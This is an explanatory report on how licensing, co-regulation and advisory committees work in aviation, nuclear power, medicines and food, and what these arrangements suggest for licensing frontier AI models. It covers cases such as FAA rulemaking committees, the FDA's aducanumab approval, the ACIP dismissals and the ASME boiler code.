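# Co-regulatory and multistakeholder bodies in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and food as models for licensing frontier AI

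## What licensing and co-regulation mean

Governments license some dangerous activities, which means that nobody may run a nuclear reactor, carry passengers by air or sell a new medicine without permission from a public authority. But manufacturers, trade bodies, private inspectors and outside experts write many of the standards, run most of the tests and audit one another, usually under an agency that can overrule them. Lawmakers and researchers are now asking whether a similar division of labour could work for frontier AI models, the most capable models in existence. They are asking who should decide whether a developer may release such a model, and what part industry and outside experts should play in that decision.

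Rival proposals for regulating AI were circulating in the US Congress in December 2026, with no clear consensus on which could become law (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Under a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, only a federal judge could block a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. In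 September, the heads of the largest AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures.

### Licences, certificates and approvals

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be illegal without it. The authority can refuse, suspend or revoke the licence, or attach conditions to it. A firm that fails to earn a voluntary certificate may lose customers, but it can go on selling. Some licences are called certificates. For example, the airworthiness certificate that the US government issues for a civil aircraft is a licence, because the aircraft may not legally fly without it.

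Approval regulation licenses a product on the basis of evidence. The product's maker must submit test results before anyone may sell or use it, as with new medicines. Other licences apply to companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charter would license companies and also require federal approval for each high-risk system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) compares the charter to the oversight of national banks.

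Governments must also choose when in an AI model's development to require a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides development into assembling computing hardware, training the model and deploying it, and argues that a government could license any or all of these stages. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Licensing deployment alone would come too late to prevent some dangers, because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before its developer applied to release it.

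The US agencies that license the older industries differ in what they control:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, approves aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots. It leans heavily on manufacturers' own engineers to check designs on its behalf.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an independent commission that licenses civilian reactors and the use of nuclear materials. It stations inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down.
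- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, must find a new drug safe and effective before its maker may sell it. Most foods need no approval of this kind, so there the agency sets standards and inspects plants, while the Department of Agriculture looks after meat and poultry.

Britain has separate regulators doing comparable work in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and food. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) recommends drawing lessons for AI from them, though it concedes that none is a perfect analogue.

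### Who does the regulating

In co-regulation, private parties do part of the regulating under a public authority that can approve, overrule or replace them. Without that authority, the arrangement is pure self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, rates self-regulation as the weakest of the four scenarios it compares. An industry group can bind its members, but not a company that declines to join or someone who modifies a model whose weights are public. It also lacks a trusted outsider to vouch for what its members report about themselves.

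*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), the source of much of this vocabulary, uses "coregulation" more narrowly, for rules that an industry association runs with government oversight. In its example, Australian supermarkets, the national competition agency and consumer groups negotiated a code for checkout scanners, under which a customer who caught a wrong price got the item free. Shoppers did much of the enforcing, and the retailers avoided a law that would have required a price sticker on every item.

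A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes and enforces rules for its members. It may or may not answer to a public agency. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that FINRA functions only because the SEC oversees it and nearly a century of securities law supports it. A copy of FINRA without the agency and the statute would be much weaker.

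A multistakeholder body divides its seats among several affected groups, such as firms, workers, users, independent experts and government. It differs from an expert panel, whose members are chosen for what they know. A toxicologist on a panel gives her own reading of the data, whereas a union delegate on a stakeholder body speaks for the union's members and may have to answer to them for a bad deal. Disagreement on an expert panel suggests that the evidence is unclear, but members of a stakeholder body may disagree even when the evidence is clear, because they want different things.

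Treating regulation as a set of tasks is useful because a government can assign each one separately. Each task has been, or could be, carried out by any of four kinds of party.

| Task | State | Industry body | Private third party | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Agency scientists | Trade association committee | Outside academics | Company engineers |
| Writing rules | Agency regulations | Code for members | Technical society's standard | Company rules that an agency ratifies |
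| Testing | Government laboratory | Shared industry laboratory | Independent laboratory | Manufacturer's own trials |
| Certifying | Agency certificate | Association's seal | Certification company | Staff who sign on the agency's behalf |
| Auditing | Government inspectors | SRO examiners | Outside auditors | Internal compliance group |
| Punishing | Fines, prosecution, loss of licence | Fines or expulsion of members | Lawsuit by a union or citizens' group | Discipline of staff |
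| Renewing | New licence term | Renewed membership | Reissued certificate | Scheduled review of the company's own plan |

The state can delegate some regulatory tasks and keep others. A firm might write its own rules while government inspectors enforce them, or the government might write the rules and leave enforcement to the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the choice to a company's decision whether to make a part or buy it. They argue that the state should contract out a regulatory task when someone else can do it more cheaply and effectively. They also warn that a legislature short of money may shift testing to firms even where this costs more in total, because the expense doesn't appear in the public budget.

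### The case for sharing the work

Firms know more than their regulators. Smith found in 2024 that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government. The same gap exists in older industries, where regulators also have too few inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1989 estimate that American regulators monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year for unannounced visits of more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

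Company inspectors can also do things that officials cannot. A quality manager told Braithwaite that he slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them or just write down the expected result. Industry bodies have also inspected a larger share of firms. FINRA's forerunner inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the remaining dealers the following year. These examples show that private inspections were more common and that the inspectors knew where to look, but they don't show that the inspections were tougher.

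Technology also changes faster than statutes. When researchers identify a new industrial carcinogen, an agency may spend years drafting a rule for every kind of factory, and firms wait for the final rule before they invest in controls. A rule for a single firm takes less negotiation and sets less of a precedent. Detailed government rules also tend to lock in the safety methods that were current when they were drafted, which would be a serious handicap in AI.

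The remaining argument is that competition makes outside enforcement necessary, even if industry supplies the knowledge. A company that spends extra months on safety gives its rivals time to gain on it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He urged competitors to take similar steps and, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports, also asked for legislation. A rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who worked in the US price-control office during the Second World War, suggests why appeals to competitors may not be enough. He reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the government credibly threatened the 5 percent.

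### How Ayres and Braithwaite combine persuasion and force

Ayres, a legal scholar, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, wanted a way out of the quarrel between people who trust firms and people who would punish them. They start from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory and an agency each choose between cooperating and taking advantage of the other. Scholz's illustrative figures give the tons of sulphur that the factory removes and what the year costs it:

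| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues the goal of the law | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other does, the firm saves a million dollars by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. In a single encounter, the firm therefore evades and the agency is strict, which yields 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would be better off with 100 tons at $2 million. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can cooperate at first, punish evasion promptly and forgive a firm that returns to compliance. Evasion then no longer benefits a firm that cares enough about future dealings.

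The enforcement pyramid arranges this strategy into a series of escalating steps. At the wide base, the agency uses persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence. At the narrow top, it revokes the licence permanently. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the intermediate sanctions matter a great deal. An agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's managers know this. A regulator that could only ban outright an AI model that thousands of businesses depend on would be in the same position.

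They also draw a pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct government command at the top. In a later summary, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of the lower levels until they fail. That presumption is hard to apply where the first failure could be a disaster, which helps explain why nuclear and aviation regulators require permission in advance. But a regulator can require advance permission and still rely mostly on negotiation. Braithwaite and a colleague studied 96 Australian agencies and called one group, which included drug regulators, "benign big guns". These agencies could keep a costly product off the market but hardly ever did, and instead used that power as leverage in negotiations.

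Enforced self-regulation is in the middle of the industry pyramid. Each firm writes safety rules to fit its own operations, and the agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm pays for an internal compliance group, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough enough. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's own approved rules is an offence. Firms too small to afford such a group stay under ordinary inspection. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California and New York already require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. This resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves or rejects the frameworks.

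### Capture, and a third party at the table

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it regulates over the public interest. Any scheme of shared regulation faces this risk, because the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The Australian study found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors dealt repeatedly with the same companies, and when many inspectors had come from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions foster both trust and leniency. Frontier AI closely fits these conditions because it has few developers and specialists are scarce.

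Their model represents capture as a weight, α, that the agency gives to the firm's interests:

captured payoff = (1 − α) × agency's own payoff + α × firm's payoff

Suppose we rescale the firm's results in Scholz's example so that its best outcome counts as 125 and its worst as 50, like the agency's. If the agency gives weight α to the firm's results and 1 − α to its own, it scores 50(1 − α) + 125α for tolerating evasion and 75 for punishing it. It therefore prefers to tolerate evasion once α exceeds one third. Ayres and Braithwaite do not treat every form of capture as harmful, though, because some sympathy for the firm can stop officials from demanding expensive equipment that adds little.

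Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating their inspectors, but this also destroys the familiarity that makes cooperation work. Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism instead. A third party, typically a union or a public interest group, gets access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same legal right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a unionised factory, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, question the findings and receive the report. If the inspector let a dangerous machine run, the representatives could go to court themselves.

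The third party can have its own interest in the outcome. For example, an association of car rental firms might be a good watchdog over car quality. The third party can also be captured, so rival groups must be able to compete for its seat.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical, and they expect consumer delegates to carry less weight than industry engineers on a technical committee. They say tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no source of information. Information is hard to get in AI, where the relevant facts concern unreleased models inside a few companies. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" would supply some of it, but access alone gives nobody a vote or a right to sue. Jayapal's charter would put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on company boards. They would have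 votes, but might struggle to judge a technical safety claim without their own staff.

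## Consultative committees and how far their advice binds the regulator

Many outsiders take part in American regulation by serving on advisory committees. They vote on recommendations, but the agency makes the decision. Federal ethics law treats experts and stakeholders on these committees differently. A scientist on an expert panel normally serves as a "special government employee", a kind of temporary official. She commits a crime if she knowingly takes part in a matter that affects her own finances, unless the agency has given her a waiver or an exemption applies. An airline executive or union officer on a stakeholder committee serves as a "representative", to whom this prohibition does not apply.

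An aircraft manufacturer's delegate may help draft a rule that will cost or save her employer millions. But a cardiologist with a large shareholding in a drug company must sell the shares, get a waiver or miss the meeting on the company's drug.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because industry advisers had been meeting officials in private. The Act applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders in order to get the group's collective advice. The agency must then do the following:

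- It writes a charter that states the committee's task, and normally has to renew the charter every two years.
- It chooses members who are fairly balanced in their points of view, and guards against undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints them.
- It announces each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, normally at least 15 days ahead, and lets the public attend. It may close a session to protect trade secrets or classified material, but must give its reasons in writing.
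- It assigns a federal official to approve the agenda, attend every meeting and adjourn it if necessary.
- It keeps minutes and makes the committee's papers available.

The Act leaves the decision with the government unless another statute provides otherwise. It does not require an agency to accept a committee's advice or, ordinarily, to reply to it. Any duty to reply has to come from another law or the agency's own rules.

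The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, or meetings at which outsiders give only their individual opinions. Working groups that report to a parent committee can usually meet in private. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, follow less strict rules, and Congress has exempted some agencies and committees by name. A future AI regulator could use several of these exceptions, for example by inviting the safety chiefs of the leading developers to a private meeting and asking each for a personal view.

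### Stakeholder committees at the FAA

The FAA has had a standing stakeholder committee, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, since 1991. Its members are organisations that represent manufacturers, airlines, aviation workers, passengers and others. The FAA writes a task for the committee, such as recommending changes to fuel tank standards, and announces it in the Federal Register. The committee passes the task to a working group of engineers and other specialists, who usually meet in private. They send their report to the full committee, which debates it in public and decides whether to forward it to the FAA.

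The agency can then turn the recommendation into a proposed rule, change it or shelve it. If it proposes a rule, it must invite public comment before making the rule final, so a delegate who loses the argument in committee can make it again then.

The FAA often sets up an aviation rulemaking committee to address a single problem. Congress lets the agency exempt these committees from the Advisory Committee Act. The FAA administrator issues a charter, picks the members and sets a deadline. The committee can meet in private, and it disbands when its work is done.

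The FAA used such a committee after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people and drawing attention to pilot fatigue. Delegates from airlines and pilots' unions met over the summer and reported in September. They agreed that the rules should reflect the science of sleep but disagreed about how many hours a pilot should fly in a day, so the FAA had to decide that itself. It finished the rule in December 2011 and exempted cargo airlines over the objections of pilots' unions.

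Private talks are quick, and they make it easier for an airline to admit a weakness or for a union to compromise. But outsiders cannot see what each side gave up. The Act's balance requirement does not apply either, so anyone left off the committee has little legal basis to complain.

### The reactor safeguards committee

Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, a statutory body in 1957. The NRC's commissioners appoint its members. By law, the committee advises the commissioners on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. Members must be able to give about 100 days a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, and may have to sell securities or give up contracts and grants. They also need a security clearance.

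When a company applies to build or run a power reactor, the NRC's staff carry out the main safety review. Committee members read the application and the staff's analysis, question both the company and the staff in a subcommittee, and then agree on a report at a full meeting. The public can watch the open sessions online. The report goes to the commissioners and into the public record of the application. The NRC's senior manager usually answers it in writing. The commissioners may license the reactor against the committee's advice.

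The committee also comments on the NRC's rules. It discussed a broad revision of the reactor licensing rules with NRC staff on 8 and 9 July 2026, after several closed subcommittee sessions. It then sent the chairman a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), on 24 July. Under rules still in force in early December 2026, the committee can propose a new rule on its own initiative, and the NRC must respond within 90 days.

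### The drug advisory committees

The FDA has expert committees for different fields of medicine, such as cancer or heart disease. The agency appoints their members, mostly doctors, scientists and statisticians. It can waive a conflict of interest if it needs the member's expertise enough, but must publish the waiver before the meeting. Two seats are for stakeholder representatives. The consumer representative votes with the experts, while the industry representative joins the discussion but has no vote.

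Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points out that before the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to an advisory committee or explain in writing why it did not. The staff reviewing the drug usually decide whether to refer it, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. They also write the questions the committee will vote on. Before the meeting, the FDA publishes briefing papers on the company's clinical trials. The company and the FDA's reviewers present their cases, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the questions. The members then vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead, and explain their votes one by one.

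The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' advice. By law, the official in charge has 90 days to decide or to tell the company why there is no decision yet, and must record the reasons for a final decision.

HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* describes an analysis of the 1,217 people who testified in the public part of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their families made up 48 percent and clinicians 21 percent. Only 13 percent were public health advocates from groups not tied to a particular disease. People who hope to benefit from a drug have a strong reason to attend, but those who would pay for it through taxes or insurance premiums rarely do.

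### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes, but the agency followed favourable votes much more reliably than unfavourable ones: it approved 97 percent of the new drugs that a committee had endorsed and withheld approval from 67 percent of those that a committee had voted against.

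An earlier study seems to point the other way. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, looked at 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, across several types of medical product. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 percent of cases, and in about three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 48 of these 62 stricter decisions were refusals to approve a new product, and that the FDA later approved 29 of the 48. Many of the refusals were therefore only delays, which a study of eventual outcomes would count as agreement. The two studies also cover different products and years.

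Neither study shows how much the votes influenced the FDA. The committee and the agency's reviewers look at the same trials, and the committee reads the reviewers' analysis before it votes, so they would often agree even if the FDA ignored the vote. A better test would compare the reviewers' opinions before and after each meeting.

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. *Unwanted Advice* (Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim, 2022) found that the agency had consulted a committee on 55 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2010, but on only 6 percent of those it approved in 2021. The share fell even though the agency had to explain why it had not consulted a committee.

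### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known case of the FDA overriding a committee. Biogen had run two nearly identical trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease and stopped both because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis of fuller data showed a benefit in only one trial. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voting members said no, and the other was uncertain.

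The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, using its accelerated procedure, which allows approval based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on this basis for approval. Several members resigned, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One was Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who thought it might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember". He later co-wrote both of Daval's studies, so one of the FDA's sharpest critics helped produce much of the evidence on its use of committees.

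Congress made the FDA responsible for the decision, and the accelerated procedure was lawful. A committee can also be too cautious about a disease with few treatments. But the agency changed the question after the committee had answered it, and it could have called a second meeting. The committee's public vote still gave other institutions reason to re-examine the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

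### Dismissing the vaccine advisers

A government that dislikes a committee's advice can also replace the committee. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed others. He cited the old members' financial ties to drug companies, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* (2026). That article comes from a newsletter published by an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led. The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 shots.

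The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken the Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and set aside the panel's votes. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government appealed only the order blocking the appointees. At the hearing in October, its lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the panel because any new members might also be challenged in court. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, questioned whether Murphy had explained his legal basis for blocking the appointees.

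Critics and defenders disagree about how unusual the dismissals were. Romanik writes in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* that no earlier health secretary had dismissed the whole panel. But Glasspool Malone and Malone (2026) point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency replaced two entire scientific committees in 2021, and that a court upheld the change. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine panel. The precedent supports an official's power to replace a whole committee, but Murphy's ruling also depended on the replacements' qualifications.

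The Advisory Committee Act allowed a court to stop an unbalanced committee, but it did not ensure that a working one replaced it. ACIP has not met since December 2025. In October 2026 the CDC was seeking nominations for new members, with the appeal still pending. The law requires most private health plans to cover the vaccines that the panel recommends. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for adults aged 50 and over. Private insurers do not have to pay for it without a recommendation from the panel, and some patients have bought it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

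Romanik proposes that Congress write the panel and its members' qualifications into law and let a secretary remove members only for cause. A secretary who rejected the panel's advice would have to publicly explain why.

### Narrowing the reactor committee

The reactor safeguards committee already has a basis in statute, so President Trump could not abolish it by decree. His Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 cut its staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and directed the committee to concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Federal Register, 2025).

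The NRC published a rule to carry this out on 17 November 2026. The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it would lose the right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule sets a minimum of seven members. The committee has recently had nine, and the law allows up to 15. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

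The government argues that the committee duplicates work the NRC can now do itself. Representative Diana Harshbarger has sponsored a bill to write a narrower role into law. Her office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* says that in 1957 nuclear power was largely untested and the government had few experts of its own, but that the NRC has since built up deep expertise. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reform directs the committee's expertise to "where it matters most" (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, Newsroom America, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflects its mission. The change is expected to save less than $400,000 a year, so the case for it depends mainly on faster licensing.

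Some Democrats accepted the focus on novel issues but objected to a provision in Harshbarger's bill that would let the committee review an application only when the NRC told it to. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited a cooling vulnerability in NuScale's small reactor and a corrosion issue in Kairos Power's Hermes 2, both of which the committee had found independently. Representative Kathy Castor said the provision would "silence" the committee. She also said the NRC had lost nearly 500 professional staff in two years, as Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports. Those losses weaken the argument that the agency no longer needs a second opinion.

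The dispute over who chooses the topics matters more than the word "novel". Hermes 2 followed an earlier Kairos test reactor with a similar design, so an agency in a hurry might have classed Hermes 2 as routine. The House passed the bill in November 2026, and the Senate had not acted on it by the middle of that month.

The committee has begun to work in this narrower way. In October 2026 it reported on the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" safety topics in an application to build four reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. NRC staff finished their evaluation the same month and recommended approval, according to the *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026). One application is too few to show whether a narrower review misses problems.

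### What a committee could add to an AI licence

A licensing agency can miss a flaw in an application or accept an applicant's reasoning too readily. A committee of experts can catch such errors, and publishing its findings before the decision makes them harder to hide. For frontier AI, the most useful model is the reactor safeguards committee as it worked before 2025. A statute could require an expert panel to review each application, let the panel choose which risks to examine, and make the agency answer the panel's report in writing before granting the licence. If the agency then changed its grounds for approval, as the FDA did with aducanumab, it should have to go back to the panel.

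A stakeholder committee would be a poor judge of an individual model. Delegates from OpenAI and Google would have a commercial interest in delaying a release by Anthropic, and they would want to see the test results. The committee would be more useful for general rules, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, a question on which technical experts have no special authority.

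Finding members for the expert panel would be hard because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Strict divestment rules would keep many of them off the panel, while generous waivers would let them join despite their conflicts of interest. The FDA's non-voting industry seat is a reasonable compromise because it lets the panel hear from a developer's engineer.

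A committee of this kind cannot do the rest of a regulator's work. Its members depend largely on what the applicant and the agency's staff show them. They cannot search a company's servers, attach conditions to a licence or order a dangerous model offline, and nobody can hold them legally responsible for the decision. An agency with too few experts of its own might struggle to judge whether the committee's advice is right.

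## Delegated rule-making by industry bodies and by firms

In delegated rule-making, a body other than the legislature or the agency writes the detailed rules, whereas advisory committees mostly comment on what an agency or an applicant has written. For example, an engineering society specifies how to weld and inspect a reactor vessel, and the NRC makes those specifications binding on nuclear plants. Sometimes the government has each firm write its own rules. A juice maker, for instance, must write a plan for killing bacteria and follow it. An industry-wide code spreads the cost of expertise, but it lets some firms write rules for their rivals. A firm that writes its own plan binds only itself, though it may make the plan too lenient.

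### The boiler code

Steam boilers in American factories used to explode often, and each state had its own rules for them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common code in 1915. Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code now also covers the vessels, pipes and supports of nuclear plants. The federal government has required nuclear plants to follow parts of it since 1971, under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.55a. A change to the code becomes law as follows:

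1. A working group of volunteer engineers drafts the change. Most of them work for reactor builders, electricity companies, suppliers, insurers or consultancies, and some work for the NRC.
2. A larger ASME committee votes on the draft. No single interest may dominate the committee, at least two thirds of the votes cast must be in favour, and the committee must try to resolve every objection. The public can also comment.
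3. ASME publishes a new edition of the whole code every two years. The new edition does not yet bind any nuclear plant.
4. NRC staff review the edition and propose a rule that adopts it, adding conditions where they consider the code too weak. Anyone may comment on the proposal.
5. The NRC issues a final rule that names the edition. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, because the rule makes an outside document binding by citing it. Plants must comply from the dates in the rule.

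NRC engineers can be outvoted at ASME, but the agency can refuse any part of the resulting code. This control slows adoption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024) adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed adopting the 2023 edition only in February 2026, after ASME had published the 2025 edition. The delay is tolerable for reactors because the behavior of steel changes little in three years. With a similar delay, a standard for frontier AI models would probably be out of date before it took effect.

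The NRC has a quicker procedure for "code cases", which are alternative ways of meeting the ASME code that ASME has approved. The agency publishes a final rule straight away and withdraws it if it receives significant objections. It planned to use this procedure for code cases that need no conditions and are unlikely to meet serious objections (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024). It published one such rule on 26 September 2025, which took effect four months later (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). But these code cases are voluntary, and a rule that imposed a new cost on every plant would be much more likely to draw objections.

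Critics also complain that people must pay to read the law. ASME sells the code, and a full set costs thousands of dollars. Visitors to the NRC can read its copies, but that is little help to a small company that needs the text every day. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org could post other societies' standards online for free once the government had incorporated them into law. The societies argue that sales pay for the committees' work. A government that wanted free AI standards might have to pay for the drafting itself.

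### Writing the rules against a rival

The most serious objection to industry codes is that established companies can use them to keep out new ones. The best-known example involves ASME. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's rules on these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then answered the letter himself, implying that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's.

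The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law in 1982, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The threat of such lawsuits gives a standards body a strong reason to watch its own volunteers. Review by a government agency might not have helped, because the abuse was in a letter interpreting the code, not in the code itself. An agency that adopts an industry's AI standard would need to control the official interpretations too, or a large developer's engineers could use them to tell customers that a start-up's safeguards fall short.

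### Harmonising the rules for medicines

Drug companies once had to repeat similar studies because regulators in different countries asked for different evidence. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States began to agree on common guidelines. EUPATI, a European training programme for patients, explains that their organisation became an association under Swiss law in 2015. It is now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and it has an Assembly of regulatory and industry members. New guidelines go through five steps:

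1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document and tries to reach consensus on it.
2. The Assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus to proceed, as a RAPS textbook describes. The regulators then adopt the document as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator asks for comments under its own country's procedures, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulatory members of the Assembly adopt the final guideline.
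5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

Industry experts can hold up a draft during the first two steps by withholding their agreement, and patients' groups can comment in the third, but only regulators vote on the final text. For example, the regulatory members adopted a guideline on using patient records and similar data to study drug safety on 4 September 2025 (European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH to implement M14 Guideline for post-marketing safety submissions*).

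This procedure is also slow. A revision of the guideline on how to run clinical trials took from late 2019 to January 2025. It came into effect in the European Union that July, and the FDA published it in September. Regulators that belong to the council must implement its guidelines, according to ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers. But the FDA issues them as guidance. An American company may therefore legally use another method if it can convince the agency that the method meets the law, though few want to take that risk with an expensive trial.

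In food, the equivalent body is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies founded in 1963. Its members are governments, so industry groups can attend as observers but cannot vote. Most standards pass through eight steps and the commission seeks consensus, which can take years. In 2012, after long disagreement over residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, it held a vote and adopted limits by 69 to 67. Codex standards are voluntary, but a country that follows them is largely safe from challenge at the World Trade Organization, while one with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically.

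### Spinach and lettuce

In 2006 an outbreak of *E. coli* from bagged California spinach made about 200 people ill and killed three. Buyers stopped trusting the whole crop, even from careful farms. The following year the industry set up the California Leafy Green Marketing Agreement under a state marketing law. Shippers of lettuce, spinach and similar crops join voluntarily, but members must follow its safety rules and buy only from farms that do the same. Members handle 99 percent of the leafy greens grown in the state, according to Blue Book Services' *California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement Board statement on required water standards* (2019). Membership is hard to refuse because many large grocery chains buy only from members.

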